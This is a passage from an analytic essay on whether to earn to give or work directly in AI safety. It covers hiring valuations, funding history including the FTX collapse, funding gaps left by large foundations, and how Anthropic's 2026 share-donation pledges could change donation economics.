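The same discussion showed how rough the readers' valuations were. Their answers implied that a five-point improvement in US AI policy, on a scale where the expected outcome is 50, was worth about $8 million to a grantmaker. One critic found that absurdly low for influence over the government that can regulate the leading AI companies. Another participant thought the scale was so badly defined that almost any clarification would change his answer drastically. Someone also pointed out that adding one person to a MATS group costs only a fourth or a fifth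 of the roughly $100,000 at which the readers valued a researcher. This may be less of a bargain for donors than it looks, because the last person admitted is probably weaker than the typical graduate the readers valued, and other people have usually paid for part of that person's earlier training.

AI safety experts have also said which kinds of people they want, without giving dollar values. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, sent a survey to 54 experts at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 19 replied. They named the groups they wanted the field to try harder to recruit, taking into account how difficult each would be to reach. Information security specialists came top, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Experts who worked on governance put current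 policymakers second.

Many of them wanted people with seniority and recognised expertise. When Justen and colleagues asked what was going badly, respondents mentioned too much unhelpful research, too little time and, in at least one case, too much funding. The survey received few replies, all from people the organisers knew of, so it supports only a rough conclusion. The field seemed short of experienced specialists, and the multimillion-dollar valuations may not apply to a recent graduate with general ability.

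### Why organisations that value hires so highly hire so few

Commenters on the 2018 survey described organisations whose hiring was limited by things other than a lack of good applicants. This is hard to reconcile with a junior employee being worth hundreds of thousands of dollars beyond their pay, since an organisation should then hire as fast as it can. A manager who hired for Rethink Priorities and the charity group Charity Science wrote that he had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning away strong applicants for senior posts as well. He was limited by money, a shortage of managers and a wish not to grow too fast, and he would not have given up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire. Jon Behar, of the anti-poverty charity The Life You Can Save, said that money was overwhelmingly the constraint there too.

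The manager wondered if he attracted stronger applicants because he put less weight on the long-term future than most of the surveyed organisations did. If so, his experience would be less applicable to AI safety. Another commenter was surprised that he seemed to see such small differences between applicants. He replied that he did see large differences, but that many of the people he rejected would still have been well worth employing.

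80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gave four explanations, without deciding how much each one matters. One is that the leaders were wrong. Most seem to have spent a couple of minutes on the question. They may overvalue a hire because losing a colleague is easier to picture than all the ways the team would adapt, or everything it could do with an extra million dollars. They may also like to think highly of their own staff. But leaders might instead give too low a figure because they worry that a high one would put donors off, or because they forget that a junior hire may later become a manager and make further hiring possible.

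Large valuations are possible, however. GiveWell had about 25 employees at the time and directed around $100 million a year to charities. If one researcher improved the average impact of that money by 3%, the gain would be worth $3 million a year. Deducting $100,000 a year for salary and $1 million a year for managers' time, which is 80,000 Hours' deliberately high estimate, would leave $5.7 million over three years.

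The explanation that best accounts for both the high values and the rejections has to do with fixed costs. Suppose that anyone the organisation hires takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time each year. 80,000 Hours compares three applicants:

| Applicant | Output per year | Value after management time |
|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $0 |

A produces only 36% more than B but is worth five times as much to the organisation. C is nearly as productive as B but is not worth hiring. The organisation would therefore try hard to keep A but still reject C. In practice the differences may be larger, because a trusted, independent employee needs less of a manager's time and a poor fit needs more.

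Hiring costs also make an existing employee more valuable than an equally good applicant. If finding and testing someone takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000 (another invented figure), a person who has already been through the process is worth $100,000 more than one who has not. The process can also be slow. In Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts, staff usually could not tell who would suit the job until about two months into an in-person trial.

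The remaining explanation is that some organisations can raise money easily, so they would give up an employee only for a large sum. That is a reason not to earn to give for such an organisation, but someone could still donate to a poorer one.

Organisations can't always overcome hiring difficulties by offering more pay. One leader in the 2017 survey guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10%. Several others said that existing staff would expect the same rise. If an organisation with ten equally paid employees raises everyone's pay by 10% to attract an eleventh, the rises cost as much as one existing salary, on top of the new hire's pay.

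80,000 Hours concluded that job seekers should not rely on the exact numbers. It thought the numbers mattered most to people already working at the surveyed organisations, and second most to people choosing between working at one of those organisations and donating to it. It also drafted a better question, which asks an organisation's leader to compare two offers from a genie. The genie will either create an applicant who is better than the next-best one by the same percentage as the organisation's last hire seemed to be, or give a sum of money to any people or organisations the leader names. The leader says how large the sum must be to make the offers equally valuable.

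This question would account for replacements and stop a rich organisation from undervaluing money it could not use itself. The 2024 survey accounted for replacements by asking about second-choice applicants. But the compensation in its question still went to the organisation, so a donor who would give elsewhere would need to adjust the answer using *m*.

### The argument over "talent gaps"

The surveys added to a message 80,000 Hours had been promoting for some time. Its *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) had urged members of the movement to think less about shortages of money and more about shortages of people. *The career and the community* (2019) called the phrase "talent-constrained" very misleading. Talented people, especially recent graduates with little work experience, had taken it to mean that organisations needed them, and grew disillusioned with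 the movement when they could not find jobs.

80,000 Hours accepted some of the blame. Its *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, published in November 2018, explains that fields are short of specific skills rather than of talent in general. For AI, it lists machine-learning researchers who understand safety and can lead new areas of research; people who can run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff; strategy researchers who can bring order to a confused new field; and policy experts with the standing to work in influential government positions. The more specific the need, the fewer people can fill it. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added warnings to its older articles, pointing readers to this explanation.

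The article also defines "talent-constrained" more strictly. An organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. In the formula's terms, such people could not donate the break-even amount.

This definition has a weakness, noted in a footnote. One organisation might need a chief operating officer and another a community organiser, with each post worth the same to the organisation filling it. Good operating officers could earn far more in business than good community organisers could. The organisation looking for an organiser would then count as more talent-constrained, purely because its candidates could donate less.

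The complaint came up again in February 2026, when Nick (2026) asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why well-funded groups working on supposedly urgent problems did not create more jobs for the excellent candidates they were rejecting. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, replied that many people with impressive credentials lack the skills and background knowledge the jobs require. He added that organisations often have too few managers to take on more staff, and that many good jobs exist outside effective altruism organisations.

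Nick objected that technology companies that urgently needed staff during the pandemic had hired people who were not perfect fits and trained them. If AI safety groups lack managers, he wrote, somebody should pay for managers and training. By his argument, donors might be able to help even where organisations say that people are their main constraint, but that depends on whether suitable managers are available. Another commenter, drawing on conversations with mid-career professionals, thought that many were. In this commenter's view, organisations overlooked them because they preferred applicants with a couple of years' experience inside the movement to people who had held more responsible jobs outside it.

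## AI safety funding up to 2025 and what large funders leave unfunded

The value of a donated dollar depends on how much other people are giving. A funder that chooses well pays for the best projects first and stops when its budget runs out. The quality of the last project it accepts is its funding bar, and the next donor can expect to fund a project slightly below that bar.

Suppose ten projects each need $1 million, and their values run from 10 down to 1. Funders with $8 million pay for everything worth 3 or more, so another donor's $1 million goes to the project worth 2. If the funders lose $3 million, they stop at the project worth 6, and the other donor can fund the one worth 5. If two new projects worth 7 also appear, the donor can fund one worth 7. A donation becomes more valuable when money leaves a field and when good applicants enter it, and both happened in AI safety in 2022.

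### From almost no money to plenty

Few philanthropists supported AI safety before 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. In 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field was spending only about $9 million a year.

Open Philanthropy also began working on AI safety in 2015. Berger and Oehlsen, two of its leaders, recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the field was so new that there were few obvious things to fund. Staff did not know, for example, whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would lower the risk or favour countries with weaker safety standards. They funded academic research, new institutions and training for newcomers, and often backed grantees who disagreed with each other. By 2019, donors in the effective altruism movement were spending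 about $40 million a year on AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours.

AI safety funding became much easier to get in 2021 and 2022, after booms in technology shares and cryptocurrencies made several donors much richer. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, more than the entire field had spent in 2017. Open Philanthropy made about $73 million of AI safety grants in 2022, so an engineer giving $50,000 a year added little by comparison.

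### The rise and collapse of FTX

The largest new funder of 2022 existed because of earning to give. Sam Bankman-Fried was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met MacAskill in 2012. He wanted to work on animal welfare, but MacAskill suggested he might do more good by earning a lot and giving it away. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street and donated about half his pay. In 2017 he left, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Two years later he co-founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Forbes* put his wealth at about $26 billion at its peak, and he said he would give nearly all of it away.

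The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, planning to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By August it had awarded about $32 million for AI safety. The grants ranged from $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant out of language models, to $30,000 for prizes in a research competition. The fund seems to have accepted only about 4% of applications.

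In November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the company could not pay them because billions of dollars of their money had gone to Alameda. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

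Most grantees who were still waiting for their money never got it. Others had to give money back. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company recover some of the payments it made before it collapsed, especially those from the last 90 days (for FTX, from mid-August 2022). Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

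The Future Fund's money had also led some people to quit well-paid jobs, including jobs they had taken in order to donate, to start safety organisations or do research. Nobody seems to have counted these people, though there may have been hundreds. Within months the money was gone. If an engineer who had been donating $100,000 a year left to live on a $100,000 grant, other donors had to find an extra $200,000 a year to replace the donations and fund the grant.

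Open Philanthropy paused most of its new grants for work on the long-term future and resumed about two months later with a higher bar for funding. The collapse of FTX was one reason. Another was the fall in shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company, which lost almost two thirds of their value during 2022. Most of Good Ventures' money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Grants for AI safety from Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund and two smaller funds came to about $117 million in 2022. In 2023, without the Future Fund, the total fell to about $80 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, softened the fall by increasing its AI safety grants from about $7 million to about $30 million. These totals are rough because they count multi-year grants in the year the funder approved them, and because the Future Fund may never have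 paid some of its awards.

A donor who kept earning through the collapse could therefore fund better projects in 2023 than in 2022. People who had moved to direct work had to compete with more applicants for less money.

### Growth in 2024 and 2025

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, while the team that made them roughly tripled. Its staff thought the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If they are right, good projects went unfunded in 2024 because too few people were available to find and check them. Outside donors could have funded some of those projects.

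Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that the organisation was slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. It tried to catch up early in 2025, when Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals for about $40 million of grants over five months, as much as the technical team had given in all of 2024, and offered to spend substantially more if the applications were good enough.

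The $140 million covers only part of Coefficient Giving's work on AI. Its 2026 *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports combined commitments for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organization expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

| Year | Approximate amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9m | Spending across the field |
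| 2019 | $40m | Donors in the effective altruism movement |
| 2022 | $117m | Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2023 | $80m | The same funders without the Future Fund |
| 2024 | $168m | Coefficient Giving alone, for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351m | Coefficient Giving alone, for the same kinds of work |

The rows differ in scope, so the table shows the direction of change better than its exact size. Totals for the whole field are even less certain. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 (roughly $9 billion to $15 billion) as they gave to AI safety and security in 2024, which implies between $450 million and $750 million for AI. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's funders, gives figures that add up to only about $540 million for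 the six funders with clear estimates for 2025, although funding grew fast that year. The two sources must be counting different things.

In the bulletin, Coefficient Giving accounts for about $400 million of that $540 million, or nearly three quarters. Some of this came from other donors. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Still, a decision by one foundation could cut off most of the philanthropic money for a given kind of safety work.

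### What Good Ventures leaves to others

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described the effects of this concentration after advising on an SFF grant round. Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures. The foundation had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including:

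- many Republican-leaning think tanks;
- organisations in the rationality community, a movement concerned with clear thinking, among them MIRI and Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong;
- outreach to high-school students;
- research on whether digital minds could have experiences that matter morally.

Many think tanks outside the US also avoided Good Ventures' money because they did not want to seem influenced by an American organisation. Todd guessed that groups in these categories had access to only about 25% of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that they faced a funding bar in the SFF round 1.5 to 3 times as high as they would have with access to Good Ventures. SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million but gave over $19 million because it found so much worth funding, and it still left gaps. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, received $250,000,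 and Todd would have been happy to see it get $1 million.

Individual donors can also fund small or urgent projects. A foundation with few grantmakers can easily miss a new group that needs less than $250,000, or a researcher who needs an answer next week. Todd suggested that individuals act as "angel donors", paying for a group's first months and then introducing it to a large funder. This works only if the donor can judge projects well or knows someone who can.

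US tax law creates a funding gap for lobbying, regardless of foundations' preferences. Ordinary charities (501(c)(3) organisations) can do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates, while 501(c)(4) organisations can lobby without limit and do some election work. A private foundation such as Good Ventures faces severe restrictions on funding lobbying, but an individual can fund it directly.

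Individuals usually get no tax deduction for a gift to a lobbying group, which makes it more expensive. If a donor saves tax at a rate *t* on gifts to charity, a dollar given to a lobbying group has to do this much more good to be worth it:

required advantage = 1 ÷ (1 − *t*)

For a donor with a 35% tax rate, a $100,000 gift to a research charity costs $65,000 after the tax deduction. Gifts for lobbying aren't deductible, so the same $65,000 funds only $65,000 of lobbying, and each lobbying dollar must do about 1.54 times as much good to match the research gift. For a donor who pays little tax, the two gifts cost nearly the same.

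*Stop donating to AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the advantage of lobbying is larger than this. It claims that research charities are no longer very short of money, that political advocacy is, and that donors should therefore switch even if they lose the tax deduction. The first two claims fit the growth in research grants and the legal limits on foundations. It is much less clear whether the extra lobbying would succeed. Berger and Oehlsen describe a well-financed opposition to many AI safety efforts, which could mean that small sums achieve little or that advocates urgently need more money. They also warn against letting safety become a partisan issue, which a clumsy campaign could encourage.

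Foundations cannot give to candidates' campaigns, and individuals can give only limited amounts. In the 2025–26 federal elections, one person may give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A billionaire has the same limit as an engineer and cannot legally repay other people for donating. A hundred engineers who each give a candidate $7,000 therefore provide $700,000 that no single rich donor could replace. A rich donor could replace their gifts to super PACs, political groups that work independently of candidates and can accept gifts of any size.

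The caps also reduce the advantage of a high salary. Many people in direct work could afford $7,000 for one candidate they thought especially important. Someone earning to give could donate that much to each of ten candidates, if that many are worth supporting.

Groups that organise protests or campaign to halt the development of advanced AI are a poor fit for large funders, which have reputations to protect, and for funds that choose projects to appeal to a wide range of donors. An individual can support such a campaign without answering to other donors or worrying that it will embarrass other grantees. But a funder may also avoid a campaign because it expects the campaign to do harm, so the donor needs to know why it lacks funding.

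### Does an outside dollar do 2 to 5 times as much?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that when outside donors ask for advice, it can typically recommend opportunities it believes are "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". It gives four reasons: Good Ventures declines some excellent projects, many organisations need more varied funders, independent donors can correct the large funder's mistakes, and the field has too little money for the size of the risk.

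Only the first three can explain why an outside dollar does more than one from Good Ventures. The fourth, a general shortage of money, makes both more valuable. The article gives no calculation for the figure, and Coefficient Giving was inviting donors to use its advice, so the claim needs checking against other evidence.

Some of the advantage is supposed to come from matching. Many top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one funder, so an extra dollar from somebody else allows them to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. This sounds as if it doubles the donor's impact, but Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. Let a marginal dollar from Good Ventures be worth 1 and a dollar at the grantee be worth *v*. The grantee gets two dollars and Good Ventures loses one from its other grants, so:

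value of the outside dollar = 2*v* − 1

The match adds value only if *v* is above 1, meaning a dollar at the grantee is already worth more than one Good Ventures spends elsewhere. If *v* is 1, the outside dollar is worth 1. For it to be worth 2, *v* must be 1.5, and for it to be worth 5, *v* must be 3.

Organisations that Good Ventures won't fund offer no match, so an outside dollar given to them is worth only *v*. Todd's estimate of a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high suggests that *v* is also about 1.5 to 3, provided that SFF's advisers judged the projects well. This supports the lower part of Coefficient Giving's range, but not a value as high as 5. Todd made his estimate separately, but like Coefficient Giving, he relied on his own judgement of the projects rather than on measured results.

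Whether a donor has any advantage depends on why a particular organisation is short of money. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads grantmaking on AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, says in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a shortage of grantmakers leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the training programme MATS. SFF hires people temporarily to find such groups and gives the groups millions after a month or two of investigation. Alexander asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same.

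Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a gap, and they have very different implications for an outside donor.

| Why the gap exists | What an outside gift probably does |
|---|---|
| The group wants other funders, whose money is scarcer | Adds money that Coefficient Giving can't easily replace |
| The group could use more money, but less well than other grantees | Does less good than Good Ventures' marginal dollar, if Coefficient Giving is right |
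| Staff funded the group recently and have no time to look again | Pays for growth sooner, but may replace a later grant |
| The group is waiting for staff to consider a renewal | Same as above |

He added that there may be no gap, because a large grant might have just gone through without outsiders knowing. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year. These cases can all look the same from outside. If a donor gives $50,000 to a group and Coefficient Giving then cuts its next grant by $50,000, the donor has in effect given the money to Good Ventures, and the gift is worth 1.

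Funding gaps can also close quickly. In January 2025, Todd thought Good Ventures was probably giving too little to technical nonprofits such as FAR.AI. By the end of the year, FAR.AI had commitments of more than $30 million, with Coefficient Giving among the main supporters, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The excluded categories can change too. The bulletin lists Moskovitz among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme announced in 2026 by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone. New wealth from AI company shares may close more of these gaps.

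Other gaps remain because there are too few people to fill them. Muehlhauser said in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (posted as lukeprog, December 2025) that most activities that would help had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders were not receiving promising applications. An individual donor will struggle to fund a project that nobody has proposed. The best outside opportunities may therefore be excellent but few, in which case 5 is possible for one gift but unlikely for the next hundred.

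The claim also applies to donors who have access to the grantmakers' private knowledge. Coefficient Giving offers tailored advice to people who give at least $250,000 a year, which is more than most salaried engineers could give. A smaller donor can give through a specialised fund or rely on personal knowledge of a group. For a donor who picks a well-known research organisation without special information, an advantage close to 1 is a safer assumption than 2.

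For the software engineer in the earlier example, the break-even donation was $270,000 a year if her dollars did as much good as the hiring nonprofit's. If they did 5 times as much, it would be only $54,000, and earning to give would easily be the better choice. The claimed multiple compares her gift with a marginal dollar from Good Ventures, so it applies to her choice only if the nonprofit's money is worth about the same as that dollar. If her offer is from one of the groups that Good Ventures won't fund, money is scarce there too, and work that the group values at $500,000 does correspondingly more good. Donating to similar groups then has no special advantage over the job, and the break-even is again $270,000.

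## Donations from AI company shares and when to give

Founders and employees of AI companies may soon be able to give far more to AI safety than the foundations that fund most of it today. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Just 0.5% of that sum would roughly match the $540 million that the six largest funders with clear estimates gave to AI safety in 2025.

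If much of this wealth reaches the field, an ordinary donor's later gifts will do less good and skilled work will be worth more in dollars.

### How shares become donations

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which employees earn over several years. Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its shares have no open market, so an employee can own millions of dollars' worth and have little cash to donate. Some private companies hold tender offers, in which investors buy shares from employees at a set price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic opened a tender offer in February 2026 that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that the price was $25.91 a share, adjusted for a later share split.

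After a company goes public, insiders usually have to wait before selling most of their shares. Under a lock-up, they agree not to sell or give away shares for a set period, which prevents a rush of sales that could push down the price. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first trading day, 19 November. *Anthropic Aktie*, on the German stock site aktiencheck, lists further releases on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and another after the annual results. The largest, of about 3 billion shares, will follow the results for the first quarter of 2027 and come no later than 17 May.

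Anthropic's co-founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year. Under the preliminary prospectus, they could transfer up to 29% from spring 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

An employee who wants to donate can sell shares, pay tax on the gain and give away the cash. In the US, giving the shares themselves usually costs less, because the donor then pays no tax on the gain. The shares can go into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that holds money the donor has committed to giving away. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. They can't take the money back, but US law sets no deadline for passing it on to a working charity.

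Anthropic also matches employees' share donations with its own shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half the staff take part. The company gives three shares for every share donated by longer-serving employees, and one for every share donated by those offered jobs on or after 17 May 2024. The matching shares carry no votes, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says such shares generally become ordinary ones when the holder sells them to an outsider.

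Suppose a long-serving employee donates 10,000 shares and Anthropic adds 30,000. At the listing price of $83, the 40,000 shares are worth $3.32 million. If a newer colleague also donates 10,000 shares, Anthropic adds only 10,000, and the total is worth $1.66 million. If the price falls by $10 before the charities sell, they receive $400,000 less from the first gift and $200,000 less from the second.

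Anthropic and its employees were already donating large amounts of stock before the listing. The employees gave shares in August 2026, and in October the company matched their gifts with about 28 million shares, then worth $2 billion. The employees' gifts must have been worth between about $670 million and $2 billion, depending on how many of them qualified for the higher match.

### What the pledges are worth

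Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading but fell below $83 within a week. By 27 November it had dropped to about $73, according to onvista's *Anthropic* (2026).

TechCrunch had estimated on the first day that, at about $95 a share, gifts from Anthropic and its employees could total $156 billion. The estimate included the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company-owned fund to which Anthropic has given 5% of its shares, but not the co-founders' pledge. At $73 a share, the same shares are worth about $120 billion. The table shows TechCrunch's figures for employee gifts and the match, scaled to both prices.

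| Source of gifts | Value at $83 | Value at $73 | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112bn | $99bn | Some from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | $62bn | No timetable announced |
| Anthropic's match | $46bn | $41bn | After employees donate |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20bn | $18bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |

The co-founders' pledge is the largest and least certain source of donations. Anthropic's listing documents call the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the co-founders could legally keep everything. The pledge's value also depends heavily on the date. A month before the listing, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same shares at $79.4 billion using the last private price.

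### How much will reach AI safety, and when

The co-founders have not decided who will receive their gifts. Anthropic has suggested that the Public Benefit Fund could make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’* reports that the company gave AI's effects on jobs as an example of what the fund might address.

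The company's other recent giving also went mostly to causes other than AI safety. Canelakes lists $200 million for work on AI and the labour market, $150 million for a programme that places early-career workers at nonprofits, $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area and $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the grant to Public First Action, about 9% of the total, clearly pays for work to reduce the risks from advanced AI.

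Employees may choose differently. TechCrunch interviewed staff and institutions and concluded that the money would probably go to AI safety research and groups connected with effective altruism, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab.

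That is still a tiny part of a staff that had reached about 5,300 by the listing. Effective altruists also give to other causes. An Associated Press report carried by KSL describes preparations at GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and at Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare.

Some safety groups may also have to turn the money down. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A nonprofit that holds donated Anthropic shares, or depends on gifts from people whose wealth is in those shares, might not qualify as a reviewer.

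If 10% of the employees' shares and the match went to AI safety, spread over ten years, the field would get about $590 million a year at $73 a share, slightly more than the six large funders gave in 2025. If only 2% did, it would get about $120 million a year, less than the increase in Coefficient Giving's commitments between 2024 and 2025. Both percentages are invented, and there is little evidence about which is closer to the truth.

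The timing is also hard to predict. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Those who can may prefer to wait, since Transformer reports that would-be buyers struggled to find Anthropic employees willing to sell before the listing. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects people enriched by AI to give more urgently than earlier donors, because they see great danger and great promise in it. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, also expects them to give quickly, though his company benefits when they open accounts.

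### What new money does to the comparison

The software engineer in the earlier example had a break-even donation of $270,000 a year, the sum of *V*, her value over replacement ($200,000); *D*, the value of what the displaced candidate would do ($50,000); and *H*, the harm of the commercial job ($20,000). Suppose new money pays for the nonprofit's best projects, so that an extra dollar there does half as much good as before, while her work does as much good as it did. Matching each of the three terms then takes twice as many dollars, so the break-even donation doubles to $540,000 a year.

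The value of her marginal dollar, *m*, stays at 1 because it is measured relative to a dollar given to the same nonprofit, and both have lost half their value. Halving *m* as well would count the loss twice.

Most people choose a job for several years, so even money that arrives slowly matters. Suppose the engineer would give an extra $300,000 a year for five years, and that her dollars do their full good in the first year and half as much in the other four. In today's dollars:

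Earning to give = $300,000 + (4 × $150,000) − (5 × $20,000) = $800,000

Direct work = 5 × ($200,000 + $50,000) = $1,250,000

When she looked at one year alone, earning to give was worth $30,000 more.

More money could also make her easier to replace. If nonprofits raise salaries and better candidates apply, the runner-up's work might be worth $400,000 a year instead of $300,000. *V* then falls to $100,000 and five years of direct work are worth $750,000, so earning to give is slightly better again. New money therefore favours direct work most clearly in jobs that few people can do even at higher pay.

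Ordinary donors also remain useful. Some groups will get little of the new money, perhaps including those that want to halt AI development. Others will want income that doesn't depend on one company's share price. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, said that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expects midsize donors to play a disproportionately large role.

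Anthropic's match also makes it easier to earn to give at Anthropic. A new employee who donates $100,000 of shares directs $200,000 to charity, provided the company would not have donated its half anyway. The employee would still have to weigh the donations against any harm the job does.

### Kaufman's argument for giving early

Jeff Kaufman, the engineer who gives away half his income and now works at a nonprofit, anticipated this a year before the listing. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), he considered drawing on his savings to give more that December, because many Anthropic employees shared his general outlook on charity and the projects he most wanted to support might soon have plenty of money. At the time, there was talk of a $300 billion valuation, and a prediction market put the listing around June 2027. The company listed seven months earlier than that,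 at five times the valuation.

Kaufman imagines having $200,000 to donate to a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. He can give it all now or split it evenly between the years. The $100,000 he could hold back would raise the charity's funding by 9% this year but only 1% next year, so he would give it all now.

Kaufman offers no formula, but a simple one gives a sense of how much the timing matters. Assume that every doubling of the charity's budget does the same amount of good, so going from $1 million to $2 million is worth as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. If other donors give *F* in a year and he adds *g*, the value of his gift is:

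value = ln((*F* + *g*) ÷ *F*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a function that rises more and more slowly as its input grows.

| Kaufman's gift | Budget this year | Budget next year | Value of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All this year | $1.2m | $10m | 0.182 |
| Half each year | $1.1m | $10.1m | 0.105 |
| All next year | $1m | $10.2m | 0.020 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios are meaningful. If he gives all $200,000 this year, it does about nine times as much good as it would next year.

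That result depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the value of a budget grows with its square root instead, returns diminish more slowly, and giving now is only about three times as good as giving next year. The calculation also assumes that the charity finds no new uses for money between the two years. If it could spend ten times as much equally well next year, there would be no reason to give sooner.

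Kaufman doubts that charities can grow that fast. He has found that programmes take time to expand while running the Nucleic Acid Observatory, so he thinks the best early gifts prepare an organisation to use more money later. GiveDirectly has done something similar on a large scale. The people it helps need mobile phones to receive their cash, so it raised investment in 2026 to build a supply chain for many more phones. An AI safety group might similarly hire managers before it has enough money for the researchers they will supervise.

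Kaufman also had a regret in mind. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, that it could take a long time to list, or that its employees could mainly fund things he cared less about. The company has now listed, but the other two risks remain. A fall in the share price would shrink the gifts, but he told Transformer that charities would not have to return donations of honestly earned shares, unlike money from FTX.

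Doubt about the new money weakens his argument but does not reverse it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that other donors give $10 million next year and a 70% chance that they give $1 million again. A marginal dollar next year is then worth (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.7 × 1) = 0.73 times as much as one given now. Waiting is better only if funding might also fall. For example, if there is a 30% chance of $10 million, a 40% chance of $1 million and a 30% chance of $500,000, a dollar next year is worth 0.03 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.03 times as much as one given now.

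**Other funders can also give early.** Large funders can anticipate the new money too. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said in July 2026 that the organization might grow a lot, partly because "we want to spend faster in response to these trends". If faster spending raises the charity's funding this year from $1 million to $3 million, a marginal dollar now does only about three times as much good as one next year, instead of ten times. The charity could also cancel the benefit of an early gift by holding it in reserve for a year.

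These objections suggest that the ninefold advantage is too high for most gifts to AI safety, but Kaufman still seems right to favor giving early for donors who know of a group that is short of money now. Some of the opportunity will probably last into 2027, because most employee shares remain locked and donor-advised funds can pay out slowly.

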